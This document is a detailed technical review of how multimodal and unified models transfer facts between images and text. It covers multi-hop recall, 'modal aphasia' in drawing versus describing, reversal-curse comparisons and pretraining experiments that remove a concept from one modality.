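When the image-trained model received a description instead of a photograph, its score on names fell by 36 points to 0.63, and having to join two facts lowered the score by another 36 points, to 0.27. With photographs, the model got about 66% of the score that perfect joining would give. The same proportion with descriptions would be 0.63 × 0.66, or about 0.42. The difference between 0.42 and the observed score is a little over twice its standard error, so crossing modalities and joining facts may interfere with each other, but one training run is not enough to be sure. Perhaps a description that only loosely matches what the model saw is a strong enough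 cue for the name but too weak for the model to recall the number as well.

Writing the name first should recover most of the accuracy lost in joining two facts, because the model can nearly always recall the number from the name. It would not help with crossing between text and images. Given a photograph, the description-trained model would still find the right name only 36% of the time, so its accuracy on numbers could not be much higher than that.

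### Why photographs might help with joining

The score of 0.65 is surprisingly high because both facts were new and the model learned them separately, and Balesni and colleagues' models performed at chance in that situation. The description-trained model's score of 0.11 is much closer to their result. With 100 people in each test, chance variation between test items cannot explain the difference between the two scores, but repeating the experiment with new people and another model would still be valuable.

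Wen and colleagues conclude that training on images supports multi-hop reasoning better, but they did not test why. One clue is that in their other runs, they taught the numbers directly from descriptions or photographs, so the model could answer without using the name.

| Names learned from | Numbers learned from | Number from description | Number from photograph | Number from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
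| Descriptions | Descriptions | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Descriptions | Photographs | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Photographs | Descriptions | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The models recalled numbers across modalities better when they had learned the names from photographs. On photographs, they scored 0.47 instead of 0.31 for numbers taught from descriptions, and on descriptions, they scored 0.50 instead of 0.39 for numbers taught from photographs. The models cannot have reached the numbers through the names in these runs, because they could hardly ever recall a number when given a name. Learning names from photographs may therefore give a model a better representation of each person, which helps it recall other facts whether or not it has to join them.

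The model that had never seen a description of these people scored 0.50 on descriptions, while the one that had learned their names from descriptions scored 0.39, so having seen more kinds of material does not by itself explain the pattern. However, the 11-point difference is only about one and a half times its standard error.

There are several other possible explanations, all of them untested in this setting:

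- Photographs may lead the model to represent the name in a form that it can use to look up the number. This would extend Shi's finding to images, but Shi's bridges were entities the models already knew, and these names were new.
- The description-trained model may link names to particular phrases in the descriptions. That could be enough to output a name without building up a representation of the person.
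- The description-trained model may be answering with the name when asked for the number. In Shi's experiments, the bridge itself made up 25% to 56% of the wrong answers after ordinary fine-tuning and a related method. Sorting the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment would show whether this happened.

Late recognition, which Venhoff and colleagues proposed as an explanation for results on questions about pictured entities, does not readily explain the advantage. If a model needs more layers to recognise a person in a photograph, it should have fewer left in which to find the number, so training on photographs should make joining the two facts harder.

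### Asking by name for a number learned from a picture

The last column of the table above covers the reverse case, in which the model has learned both a person's name and their number from photographs or descriptions and is then asked for the number given the name. Accuracy was only 0.05 to 0.08, slightly better than the roughly 0.01 expected from always guessing one of the 100 trained numbers.

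This failure has little to do with crossing modalities, since the model that learned everything from text scored 0.08. In training, the name appeared only as the answer, so to find the number, the model would have to work backwards from the name to the person's appearance, then recall the number from the appearance. Language models are known to have trouble with the backward step, a problem called the reversal curse. After learning that A is B, they often cannot say that B is A. Similarly, Nikandrou and colleagues' model learned to name cultural objects from pictures but could not describe them from their names.

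A personal assistant could easily run into this problem. If it learned a friend's name and phone number from labeled photographs, it might give the number whenever it saw the friend but fail when the user asked for it using the friend's name.

Just having the number in the picture helps even less. Wen and colleagues wrote the numbers on the training photographs but taught the model only the names, and they could almost never get it to state a number afterwards.

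### Other models that learned both facts

In *MemEIC*, Seong, Park and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 pairs of false facts. In one example, the model learned that a picture from the film *Ratatouille* showed *Finding Nemo*, and then from text that Warner Bros. distributed *Finding Nemo*. The question joining the two facts was "Which company distributed the movie shown in the picture?"

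Immediately after training with LoRA, LLaVA-1.5 recalled 99.3% of the facts about pictures and 99.9% of the facts in text. It correctly answered 80.1% of the questions that join two facts, and MiniGPT-4 correctly answered 74.1%. With a single late layer fine-tuned instead, LLaVA-1.5 scored 78.4% and MiniGPT-4 scored 47.4%.

Three of these four scores are higher than Wen and colleagues' 65%, but the test is easier. In Wen and colleagues' test, the model had to choose among 100 numbers it had learned. Here, the correct answer is the text the model has just learned, so it could output "Warner Bros." without recognising the film. After learning a pair with LoRA, LLaVA-1.5 gave its original answer to only 9.6% of questions about unrelated pictures. A control that asked the same question about a different film would show how often the model was only repeating the text it had just learned.

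*Hybrid-DMKG* (2025) sets a stricter standard by requiring a model to answer each intermediate step correctly as well as the final question. For example, after learning a new name for the person in a picture, the model might be asked for the capital of the country where that person was born.

In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the model learned only the link between picture and name, and the second fact came from pretraining. For example, the researchers might train a model to call a picture of Joe Biden "Donald Trump" and then ask which city the person in the picture was born in. The answer is not in the new training data, so the model cannot simply repeat it.

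| How LLaVA-1.5 received the new name | Gives the new name (%) | Answers other questions as if about the new person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new name | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning a late layer | 99.4 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning an early layer | 99.5 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuning the visual side | 99.9 | 54.6 |
| Examples in the prompt | 100.0 | 63.2 |

The scores in the first row are well above zero, perhaps because some answers are easy to guess or the scoring gives partial credit, so the changes are more informative than the scores. Fine-tuning a late layer taught the model the new name almost perfectly but did not help it answer further questions about the new person. The model often still answered as if the picture showed the original person. It also began to confuse the two people in text. When asked for the original person's full name without a picture, it gave the new person's name 99.1% of the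 time.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the late-layer training linked one name to the other without changing whom the model recognised in the picture. Wen and colleagues used invented people, who had no earlier identity to interfere with the new name. This may be one reason their image-trained model joined facts so well.

Fine-tuning an early layer also raised MiniGPT-4's score on the further questions, from 38.1% to 46.3%, but training its visual side added little. Training Qwen-VL's visual side made almost no difference (from 31.7% to 32.1%). Putting examples in the prompt worked better for all three models, as it had for Balesni and colleagues' text-only questions.

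## Facts a model can draw but not put into words

In the training experiments described so far, models received pictures only as input and learned to answer in text. A unified multimodal model also learns to generate pictures, so training can teach it what something looks like without requiring it to describe it in words.

### Pictures as training targets

When a model learns to write, training compares its predicted next token with the real one. Pictures need a different comparison. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who introduced BAGEL in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, add random noise to a compressed version of each training picture. The model learns to remove the noise, and the training error is the squared difference between its prediction and the correct values. The technical report *SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes a similar method that works directly on pixels:

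noisy pixel = t × clean pixel + (1 − t) × noise

Here t lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the clean picture). Suppose a pixel in the number on Arvenbrock's jersey has a clean value of 0.9 and the noise is −0.5. At t = 0.8, the noisy pixel is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, which is a good clue to the original. At t = 0.1, it is 0.09 − 0.45 = −0.36, which is almost no help in recovering the original. The model must then rely mostly on the prompt, which gives Arvenbrock's name but not the number, so it can reduce its error only by learning which digits go with that name.

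Other models learn to draw differently. Janus-Pro produces a picture as a sequence of image tokens, much as it writes text, and Harmon fills in the hidden parts of a picture over several steps. With all of these methods, a model that draws the 10 correctly gains nothing from also being able to write "10".

A model could learn to put visual details into words from captions, but captions often name a thing without describing it. A web page about a film is more likely to show the poster under the film's title than to list who stands where in the poster. Much of BAGEL's training data for understanding pictures comes from web captions and alt text, the short labels that web pages attach to images. If no text mentions a visual detail, the model can learn it only from the picture.

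### ChatGPT-5 and nine film posters

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can describe pictures it has memorised well enough to reproduce. They named the failure to do so after aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026.

They chose nine well-known, detailed film posters, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*. In separate conversations, they asked ChatGPT-5 to draw each poster and to describe it from memory, without web search. The drawings were close to the originals, but the descriptions were often wrong. For example, on the poster for the second Harry Potter film, Harry holds a sword and the elf Dobby is in the lower left corner. ChatGPT-5 wrote that Harry was holding a lit wand and that Dobby was a giant figure in the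 background. It also added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which are on the poster.

To grade the results, Aerni and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.1, compare each drawing and each description with the original poster. They merged the details it commented on into one list of requirements per poster and used it to grade both the drawing and the description. The Harry Potter list has 13 things that should be present and four that should not. They repeated the grading three times and corrected all the lists by hand. On average, the drawings failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions failed 45%.

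The requirements that certain things be absent inflate the second figure. Nobody can list everything a poster does not show, so Aerni and colleagues listed the things ChatGPT-5 had wrongly added. Nearly all of these came from its descriptions, so the descriptions were bound to fail the requirements based on them. Adding up the published counts from one grading run shows how large this effect is.

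| Requirements | Number | Failed by descriptions | Failed by drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things that should be present | 122 | 43 (35%) | 6 (5%) |
| Things that should be absent | 21 | 20 (95%) | 0 |
| All | 143 | 63 (44%) | 6 (4%) |

Excluding the second row, the descriptions still failed seven times as many requirements as the drawings. Omissions do not explain the difference either. ChatGPT-5 left out 19 of the 122 details, which is reasonable in a short description, but it got another 24 wrong, compared with three in the drawings. The descriptions also had more errors than the drawings for each of the nine posters.

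Aerni and colleagues chose posters they expected the model to know well, and when ChatGPT-5 produced several drawings, they kept the most accurate one. This suits a test of whether a model can describe what it can draw, but the 6% does not measure how well ChatGPT-5 draws posters in general. The researchers left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4 because these models could not reproduce any of the posters accurately, so the result comes from one model and nine pictures.

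A larger problem is that OpenAI has not published how ChatGPT-5 generates images. If ChatGPT-5 passes the request to a separate image model, the details of the poster may be in weights that ChatGPT-5 never uses to write text. Aerni and colleagues argue that even a separate image model would probably work from representations that ChatGPT-5 could also turn into text, since ChatGPT-5 can edit images accurately over several messages. This is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

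No one appears to have published a repeat of the poster test on a model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether newer models still have this problem. A repeat would require few resources, but web search would have to be off so that the model could not look up the poster instead of recalling it.

### Invented faces and invented words

Aerni and colleagues also ran controlled tests on two open models, Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion). For the first, they made portraits of 600 fictional people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. Each portrait had an invented name, such as Halsey Welson. They trained the models to draw the portrait when given the name, then asked multiple-choice questions about the person's features, again giving only the name. Guessing would succeed about 20% of the time:

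(1/4 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/5) ÷ 4 = 0.204

The models drew people with mostly the right features, but their text answers were about a third as accurate and barely above guessing. The features a model drew well did not tend to be the ones it described well. Janus-Pro drew eye colour less accurately than hair colour, perhaps because eyes take up little of a portrait, but its text answers were usually close to guessing for both.

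Training only to draw does not seem to have damaged Janus-Pro's ability to answer questions. On tinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 45% before the training on faces and 47% afterwards. Harmon's results call for more caution because its text abilities were weak from the start. Aerni and colleagues also discarded answers they could not interpret, which may have inflated its scores. As a check, they replaced the person's name in the question with a description of the portrait, with the features in German so that Harmon could not just match words. Harmon did poorly but clearly better than guessing, so weak language skills are not the whole reason for its failure on names.

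The second test used 840 simple images, each with a coloured and patterned background and a shape in one of the four corners. Every colour, pattern, position and shape had a made-up name, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The prompt for each image consisted of four of these names. Aerni and colleagues trained the models on 672 of the combinations and kept the other 168 for testing.

Both models drew most of the unseen combinations accurately, so they had learned what each word meant for a drawing rather than memorising whole pictures. But they did badly when asked to choose the ordinary word for a made-up one. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner in about 97% of its drawings, but when asked which corner the word meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. When asked which shape a word meant, it scored about 23%, compared with 14% for guessing.

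The small differences from guessing mean little because the test used only 22 made-up words, and the models answered one question about each. Over three training runs, that gives 12 questions about positions and 21 about shapes, so 23% is about five correct answers, where guessing would give three. The test is still big enough to show the large gap between drawing and stating, because Janus-Pro would have answered nearly all 12 position questions correctly if it could state the positions as reliably as it drew them.

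### Why they trained only the backbone

Both models have a language-model backbone and separate parts that convert pictures into the backbone's vectors and back. Aerni and colleagues trained only the backbone. If they had trained the whole model, the part that produces the final picture might have learned Halsey Welson's hair colour, while the backbone, which answers the text questions, might never have learned it. The model's failure to state the colour in text would then be unsurprising.

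Because everything else was fixed, whatever the model learned about her hair must be in the backbone. This rules out the explanation that was hardest to exclude for ChatGPT-5. The fact may still be stored in a form the model can't use to answer a text question, because a model may use different neurons in the same backbone for drawing and for writing. Nikankin and colleagues found largely separate components for text and pictures, though the models they studied took pictures as input and did not draw them.

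Some unified models divide their weights more sharply. BAGEL uses one set of transformer weights for text and for pictures it reads, and another for the picture it is generating, with the two sets exchanging information through attention. SenseNova-U1 also has separate weights for the two jobs, and it prevents text from attending to a picture that still contains noise. A question in text alone never passes through the weights for generating pictures, even if training stored the relevant fact there.

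Training could still store the fact in the first set of weights. These weights process the name in the prompt, and the picture being drawn takes information from the name through attention, so training can reduce the picture's error by changing either set. The division into two sets might cause a failure to state a fact in BAGEL or SenseNova-U1, but it cannot be the cause in Aerni and colleagues' experiments.

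### Testing 350 invented facts

Li and colleagues published a larger controlled test, Knowledge Transfer Probing, in October 2026. It covers 350 invented facts, 50 in each of seven categories. For each fact, they made a base picture and about 25 variants showing the same object in different settings. After removing faulty images, they had 8,552. One long, detailed caption describes a jersey's fabric, the armchair it hangs on and the light in the room, but not the number on its back.

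They trained BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 and their own GLM-Omni to generate these images. They also trained the models on 10,000 text questions about other things to teach them the answer format.

The table gives visual accessibility ("drawn") and textual accessibility ("stated") as percentages.

| Category | Guessing | BAGEL drawn | BAGEL stated | GLM-Omni drawn | GLM-Omni stated | SenseNova-U1 drawn | SenseNova-U1 stated |
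|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 16.7 | 20 | 14 | 70 | 16 | 32 | 20 |
| Number of objects | 25 | 42 | 14 | 46 | 24 | 34 | 32 |
| Jersey number | 0 | 4 | 0 | 72 | 2 | 88 | 0 |
| Shape of a badge | 20 | 58 | 10 | 88 | 20 | 98 | 20 |
| Larger of two countries | 50 | 60 | 24 | 24 | 40 | 98 | 68 |
| Stripes on a flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Title of a book | 0 | 36 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
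| Average | 15.96 | 31.43 | 8.86 | 54.00 | 14.57 | 61.14 | 20.00 |

Jersey numbers are the clearest example. SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of the 50 correctly but stated none of them in text, and GLM-Omni drew 36 and stated one. The numbers run from 0 to 99, so guessing would give about one correct answer in a hundred, which the table rounds to zero. The models can write two-digit numbers, and the grading favoured the text answers, since a drawing also had to show the player's name. SenseNova-U1 shows a similar failure with book titles, even though a title is already made of words. That comparison is less fair to the text answers, because the graders allowed small spelling mistakes in the drawings.

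Some of the zeros do not show a failure to transfer, because there is no sign that the model had learned the facts at all. SenseNova-U1 drew none of the flags correctly, and BAGEL drew none of the flags and almost none of the jersey numbers correctly.

### Is there any direct transfer?

Li and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that some facts transfer directly from drawing to text. BAGEL and GLM-Omni scored below guessing on average. SenseNova-U1 gave 70 correct answers out of 350, about 14 more than guessing would produce, and nine of those 14 came from the questions about which country is larger.

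On these, it answered 34 of 50 correctly. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 0.8% of the time. But the table has 12 text scores in categories where guessing often succeeds (three models in four categories), and if all three models guessed, at least one score would be this far above chance about 9% of the time. SenseNova-U1's total is slightly better evidence. Guessing would produce 70 or more correct answers about 1% of the time for a single model, and nearly 4% of the time for at least one of three. These results justify repeating the experiment with more facts, but they don't yet demonstrate transfer.

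The effect on country size, if real, may have come from the captions rather than the pictures. A vision-language model generated the captions from the images, and it might have tended to mention the larger country first. Li and colleagues' check for hints in the captions could easily have missed a pattern in word order. Listing the two countries in random order in every caption would remove this possibility.

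BAGEL's results show that random guessing is also a poor baseline. BAGEL scored only 24% on country size, and a model choosing at random between the two countries would score that low less than once in a thousand attempts. It must often have named neither country or followed some misleading pattern. A model can therefore score low despite knowing some of the facts, or score high because its habits happen to favor the right answers. A better baseline would be a copy of each model trained on the same pictures, but with the values shuffled among the entities. The copy would learn what kinds of answers to expect but not which answer belongs to which name.

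The visual scores also have a weakness, because Li and colleagues tested drawing with prompts from training but tested text recall with new questions. A model might connect a jersey number with the blue armchair in a caption instead of with the player's name. It would then draw the right number for that caption but not necessarily for a new one. Aerni and colleagues' tests with made-up words are less open to this problem because the models also drew combinations they had never seen. Prompts that put the same jersey in a new setting would show how much of SenseNova-U1's 88% depends on familiar captions.

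Whether a model has separate weights for drawing and text does not seem to predict how well it recalls facts in text. SenseNova-U1, which separates them fully, had the highest text score. However, the three models also differ in size, training and image format, and two of the three text averages are no better than guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence about architecture.

Li and colleagues also tried extra training that links drawing and answering, and let the models draw before they answered. Both can help, which suggests that the models have some of the missing facts but that a plain text question does not retrieve them.

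### A likeness to the reversal curse

Aerni and colleagues suggest that the main cause is the training data, in which many names are followed by pictures but few are followed by descriptions of those pictures. They compare the failure with the reversal curse, which occurs entirely in text.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the name came first in training, the model gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time but never gave the right name for a description. When the description came first, it gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help when they all kept the same order. Models could easily reverse a fact if it was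 in the prompt.

Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities in one test, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When Berglund and colleagues asked it for the famous child of each parent it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time.

Modal aphasia is not a reversal in the strict sense. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse as failing to answer a question about a known relation after swapping its two ends. In Li and colleagues' test, the two ends stay where they are:

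| Failure | Trained to predict | Then asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal curse | description from name | name from description |
| Modal aphasia | picture from name | words from name |

In these cases, the model never had to predict the answer during training in the form the test requires. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this matters a great deal for reversal. After they trained models to fill in hidden parts of facts, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 correctly reversed 45.0% of a set of facts about invented celebrities, and BERT-Large, an older text model, reversed 86.4%. When the researchers changed the training so that the models never had to fill in the name, both scores fell to zero.

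*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) uses a simplified model to explain mathematically why training on A → B may not teach B → A. One block of the model's weight matrix stores the link from A to B, and a different block would have to store the link from B to A. Training only on A → B leaves the second block at zero, so the correct reverse answer scores no higher than the wrong ones. Something similar may happen between drawing and writing. Learning to draw a 10 for Arvenbrock would strengthen the link from the name to the shapes of the digits, but not the link from the name to the word "10".

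Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that in models that had learned to reverse facts, the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were still far apart. This suggests that the models had stored the two directions separately. If unified models also store pictures and words separately, a model could learn to both draw and state a fact without connecting the two.

More data may not solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that most facts appear only rarely, even in a text collection as large as the internet, so many will appear in only one order. The problem is probably worse for pictures, because although a famous poster has some written descriptions, a photograph of a small local museum may be captioned with only the museum's name.

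This account explains why a description might be missing, but not why ChatGPT-5 gave such detailed wrong ones. Perhaps it guessed, using what it had learned from text about the films. Dumbledore and Snape are prominent Harry Potter characters, so someone who had read about the film but never seen the poster might reasonably guess that they appear on it.

The made-up words are harder to explain in this way. Janus-Pro could already use the word "triangle" and draw one, and it had learned to draw one for "leamasifer" as well. If it represented both words with the same internal idea of a triangle, it should have been able to give one word for the other. It may instead have learned to draw from each word separately, without learning to go from the drawing back to the word that usually produces it. Giving one word for the other would require that backward step, which makes this case closer to a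 true reversal.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, found that facts learned in text are also hard to draw, as expected if each form needs its own training. They edited the weights of three unified models so that the models would state changed facts, such as that apples are blue, and then asked for pictures without mentioning the change. With the editing method that transferred best, BLIP3o-4B gave the new answer in text for 76.3% of the edits, but only 18.5% of its pictures showed it. These models had seen many red apples before the edit, so old knowledge overriding the new may explain part of the failure. Li and colleagues' test avoids this problem because its jerseys are invented.

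Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, offer a different explanation. They argue that the backbone represents pictures and text in ways that no linear transformation can align, and that larger models will not fix this because the two modalities contain different information. Their argument is about vision-language models in general, not drawing specifically. They also have to account for the studies that found similar vectors for words and pictures of familiar things. However, similar vectors for "Jupiter" and a picture of Jupiter do not mean that every visual detail has a matching word.

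The two explanations lead to different predictions. If missing descriptions are the main cause, a model should describe a poster better the more often its training text describes that poster, even if it draws all posters equally well. This would be easy to check on an open model with searchable training data, and pretraining experiments that remove a concept from only one kind of data can test it more directly. If mismatched representations are the main cause, training on written descriptions would let the model state only the details they mention, even though it can draw others.

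Measuring probabilities as well as correct answers would also help. Berglund and colleagues found that after training in one order, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when tested in the other order, so they saw no sign of partial learning. The same check on SenseNova-U1 would compare the probability it gives to Arvenbrock's real number with the probabilities of the other 99. If the real number tended to rank higher, the model would have learned something in text that its score of zero does not show.

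## Transfer between reading images, drawing them and language during pretraining

Nearly all the experiments that taught models invented facts did so by fine-tuning pretrained models. This timing might cause the cross-modal gap. A few thousand updates after pretraining may tie a fact to one kind of input or output, whereas a model pretrained on text and images together might store the same fact in a form that works for both.

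Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. They pretrained unified models to predict ordinary text, read images (write captions for them) and draw images from captions. Their standard model had 2.3 billion parameters, with shared attention layers but separate MLPs for text and images. A frozen encoder turned each image into 256 vectors, and the model learned to draw by producing the same kind of vectors, which a decoder turned into pixels. The encoder had already learned from captioned images, so only the backbone started from scratch.

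### Adding one task to another

In the first set of experiments, Han and colleagues kept the data for one task at 50 billion tokens and added data for another until it made up 80% of the total. For a share r, the amount added is

added tokens = 50 billion × r ÷ (1 − r)

which gives 12.5 billion tokens for a share of 20% and 200 billion for 80%.

| Task held at 50 billion tokens | Task added | Effect on the first task |
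|---|---|---|
| Reading | Language | Better |
| Drawing | Language | Better |
| Drawing | Reading | Better |
| Language | Reading | Slightly worse |
| Language | Drawing | Little change |
| Reading | Drawing | Little change |

Language improved drawing even when the model drew without a prompt, so the benefit did not come only from understanding prompts better. Han and colleagues attribute the slight harm from reading images to the difference between captions and ordinary text. They found the same overall pattern with three other ways of representing images, including raw pixels.

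The models that received more added data also trained for up to five times as long. But adding drawing data lengthened training by just as much and did not help, so longer training alone cannot explain the gains. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on about 7 million instruction examples before testing how well it read images. This could have hidden a small benefit from drawing, although it did not hide the benefit from language. For the two experiments that combined reading with drawing, they started from a language model trained on 50 billion tokens of text, so those models did not learn language, reading and drawing together from the start.

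Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, found that learning to draw images can help a model read them when both tasks use the same knowledge. They trained a model to solve geometry problems from diagrams. When they also trained it to draw and edit diagrams, its accuracy on one test rose from 59.9% to 65.4%. When they used the same extra diagrams for description exercises instead, accuracy rose to 63.6%, so about two thirds of the gain seems to have come from the extra material and one third from drawing it. On a second geometry test, the description exercises helped slightly more than drawing did.

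In *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) added 350,000 drawing examples to LLaVA-1.5's training, and most of its image-reading scores improved a little. The "little change" in Han and colleagues' experiments is therefore probably an average over many skills, a few of which drawing helps.

All these scores measure general ability. If a model gets better at drawing after more training on captions, it may have learned what particular things look like, or it may only have become better at following prompts. To test whether particular facts transfer between images and text, an experimenter has to control where the model could have learned them.

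### Removing one concept

Han and colleagues did this with CLEVR, a system for rendering simple scenes of coloured objects. They rendered about a million scenes, each with one to seven objects drawn from eight colours, eight shapes and three sizes. They made captions and one to three questions with short answers for every scene. They used the captions for both reading and drawing images.

They then chose a concept, such as the colour yellow, and trained four kinds of model:

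| Model | Yellow in the reading data | Yellow in the drawing data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Reading only | Yes | No |
| Drawing only | No | Yes |
| Control | No | No |

The researchers removed yellow from the reading data by dropping every caption, question and answer that mentioned it. They did the same for red, for two shapes (sphere and cylinder), for spatial relations such as "front-left", for the size "large" and for scenes with four or more objects.

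Finally, they tested each model on the missing concept. The reading-only model had to draw scenes containing a yellow object from 100 prompts, and another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged whether the colour was right. The drawing-only model had to answer 100 questions about images, where the correct answer was always "yellow". If a model did better than the control, it must have used something it had learned from the other task.

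Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. For example, a model that had answered many questions about yellow objects could not draw one, and a model that had drawn many could not name the colour in an image. Relations, size and number transferred at least partly from reading to drawing. From drawing to reading, only number benefited, and only slightly. With 100 questions and a single training run for each condition, that benefit could easily be chance.

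These failures make it unlikely that late fine-tuning alone causes the cross-modal gap, because this training combined reading and drawing throughout. But the experiment was narrow and used artificial scenes, and it is unclear whether the models had first been trained on ordinary text. If they had, they would already have learned the word "yellow" and something about how people use it.

The reading test was also especially unfair to the drawing-only model. In training, the answer to every question about colour was one of the seven colours other than yellow. Each example raised the probability of the correct colour and lowered the probability of the rest, including "yellow". The model could have learned never to answer "yellow" even if it recognised yellow objects well. It would be fairer to ask whether two objects are the same colour, or to check whether the probability of "yellow" rises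 when the object is yellow.

Han and colleagues describe colour and shape as low-level concepts and the other three as structural ones. They suggest that reading produces sparse, abstract representations, which can guide the layout of a drawing but lack the detail needed to render a colour. A simpler explanation is that the model could build the missing structural concepts from things it had already drawn. It had drawn scenes with three objects, so it only had to add one more to make four. It had also drawn small and medium objects, and objects placed front-right and behind-left. It then only had to learn the new word's meaning from reading. But yellow is not a larger or rearranged version of any other colour in the set. One test would be to remove a colour that lies between two others, such as purple, and see whether it transfers from reading to drawing better than yellow does.

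### Faster learning after drawing

The drawing-only models nevertheless learned to answer questions about the missing concept faster than the control when given further training. Han and colleagues trained the models for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing colour or shape in both tasks, and tested them every 200 steps. Averaged over the whole period, the drawing-only models' accuracy was 0.133 to 0.273 higher than the control's, depending on the concept.

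If each model's accuracy jumped from 0 to 0.9 at some point in the 2,000 steps, making the jump 200 steps earlier would raise the average over ten tests by 0.09. The observed advantages would then mean learning the concept roughly 300 to 600 steps sooner.

Learning to read images first was much less useful for drawing. It did not help the models learn to draw colours, and it helped only slightly with shapes.

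Knowledge can therefore be present in a model without being usable. Learning to draw yellow objects had no visible effect on the model's answers, but it changed the weights in a way that made the right answers easier to learn. Training may still have changed the weights in a useful way when a model scores zero in the target modality, including in the fine-tuning experiments.

It is less clear what the models had kept. The control had seen neither yellow objects nor the word "yellow" in this training, so the drawing-only model may have benefited from being familiar with one or the other, without having linked them in a way that would help it answer questions. A second control could settle this by learning to draw yellow objects under a made-up colour name. If it then learned the ordinary name as quickly as the drawing-only model had, the advantage would come from familiarity with the colour's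 appearance.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when a concept was rare in the reading data instead of absent. They fine-tuned models on pictures of smartwatch faces that showed the time, the weather and the battery level. They removed the weather from all the captions and cut it to about 5% of the questions, but left the drawing data unchanged. Models trained only to read were poor at reporting the weather, while models that also learned to draw did much better. The results for battery level were similar but weaker.

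They also trained a probe on the vectors for the part of the picture showing the weather icon. It identified the weather with 100% accuracy in every model they checked, including those trained only to read. The information had therefore reached the backbone, but the backbone had not learned to use it in its answers. Drawing practice seems to have taught the backbone how the icons relate to the words, so that 5% of the questions was enough to teach it the rest, though that was still 3,000 of 60,000.

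For this to work, the backbone may need to relate the vectors it reads to the ones it draws. Zhang and colleagues applied a random but reversible distortion to the vectors coming in from the image encoder. The distortion barely affected models trained only to read. In one case, accuracy on the watch pictures went from 76.6% to 78.2%. Models trained on both tasks lost much of their advantage. Such a mismatch should not explain the failures with colour and shape in Han and colleagues' experiment, because their standard model reads and draws the same kind of vector.

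Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, found unused information in six larger unified models, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro. Using 2,084 pairs of images that differed in one small way, such as the number of objects, they compared how strongly the vectors used for reading and for drawing responded to the change. The drawing vectors were more sensitive in all six models and for all four kinds of change, probably in part because many unified models use a separate encoder for drawing that is designed to preserve fine detail. When the researchers trained models to use compressed versions of the drawing vectors while answering questions, average scores rose by 3.6 to 6.0 points more than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. But the models were given the picture with each question, so these results are evidence about visual perception, not about facts stored in their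 weights.

### Pretraining compared with fine-tuning

Shape and size did not transfer from drawing to words in Han and colleagues' experiment, but some shape and size facts did in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The evidence for this transfer is weak when the model only practises drawing, but much stronger when it also practises answering questions about half of the invented entities. SenseNova-U1 then gave the right shape for 68% of the badges in the other half, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and identified the larger country on every map in that half.

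Han and colleagues removed a general concept, so the drawing-only model had to answer questions about pictures with "sphere", a word it had never used that way. Li and colleagues removed only the link between one entity and a value. SenseNova-U1 could already read, draw and write about triangles before it learned that a certain badge was triangular, so it needed only one new connection between familiar things.

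Pretraining also matters, because a finished model has seen millions of captioned triangles, which may give it a shared representation of the word and the shape that a newly learned fact can attach to. A model trained on rendered scenes has far less to build on. In both Li and colleagues' experiment and Han and colleagues' follow-up, a little extra practice in answering made something learned by drawing more useful. But SenseNova-U1 improved on entities that the practice questions never mentioned, whereas Han and colleagues included the missing concept in the further training.

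Even so, prior knowledge does not guarantee transfer, as Aerni and colleagues' test with made-up words showed.

Han and colleagues also varied how early images entered pretraining. They trained each model on a trillion tokens, of which the first 0 to 800 billion were text only. The later the images were introduced, the worse the models were at reading and drawing them. However, half of the tokens after the text-only stage came from images, so the model that started with images saw about 500 billion image tokens and the model that started latest saw only 100 billion. This difference could explain much of the decline.

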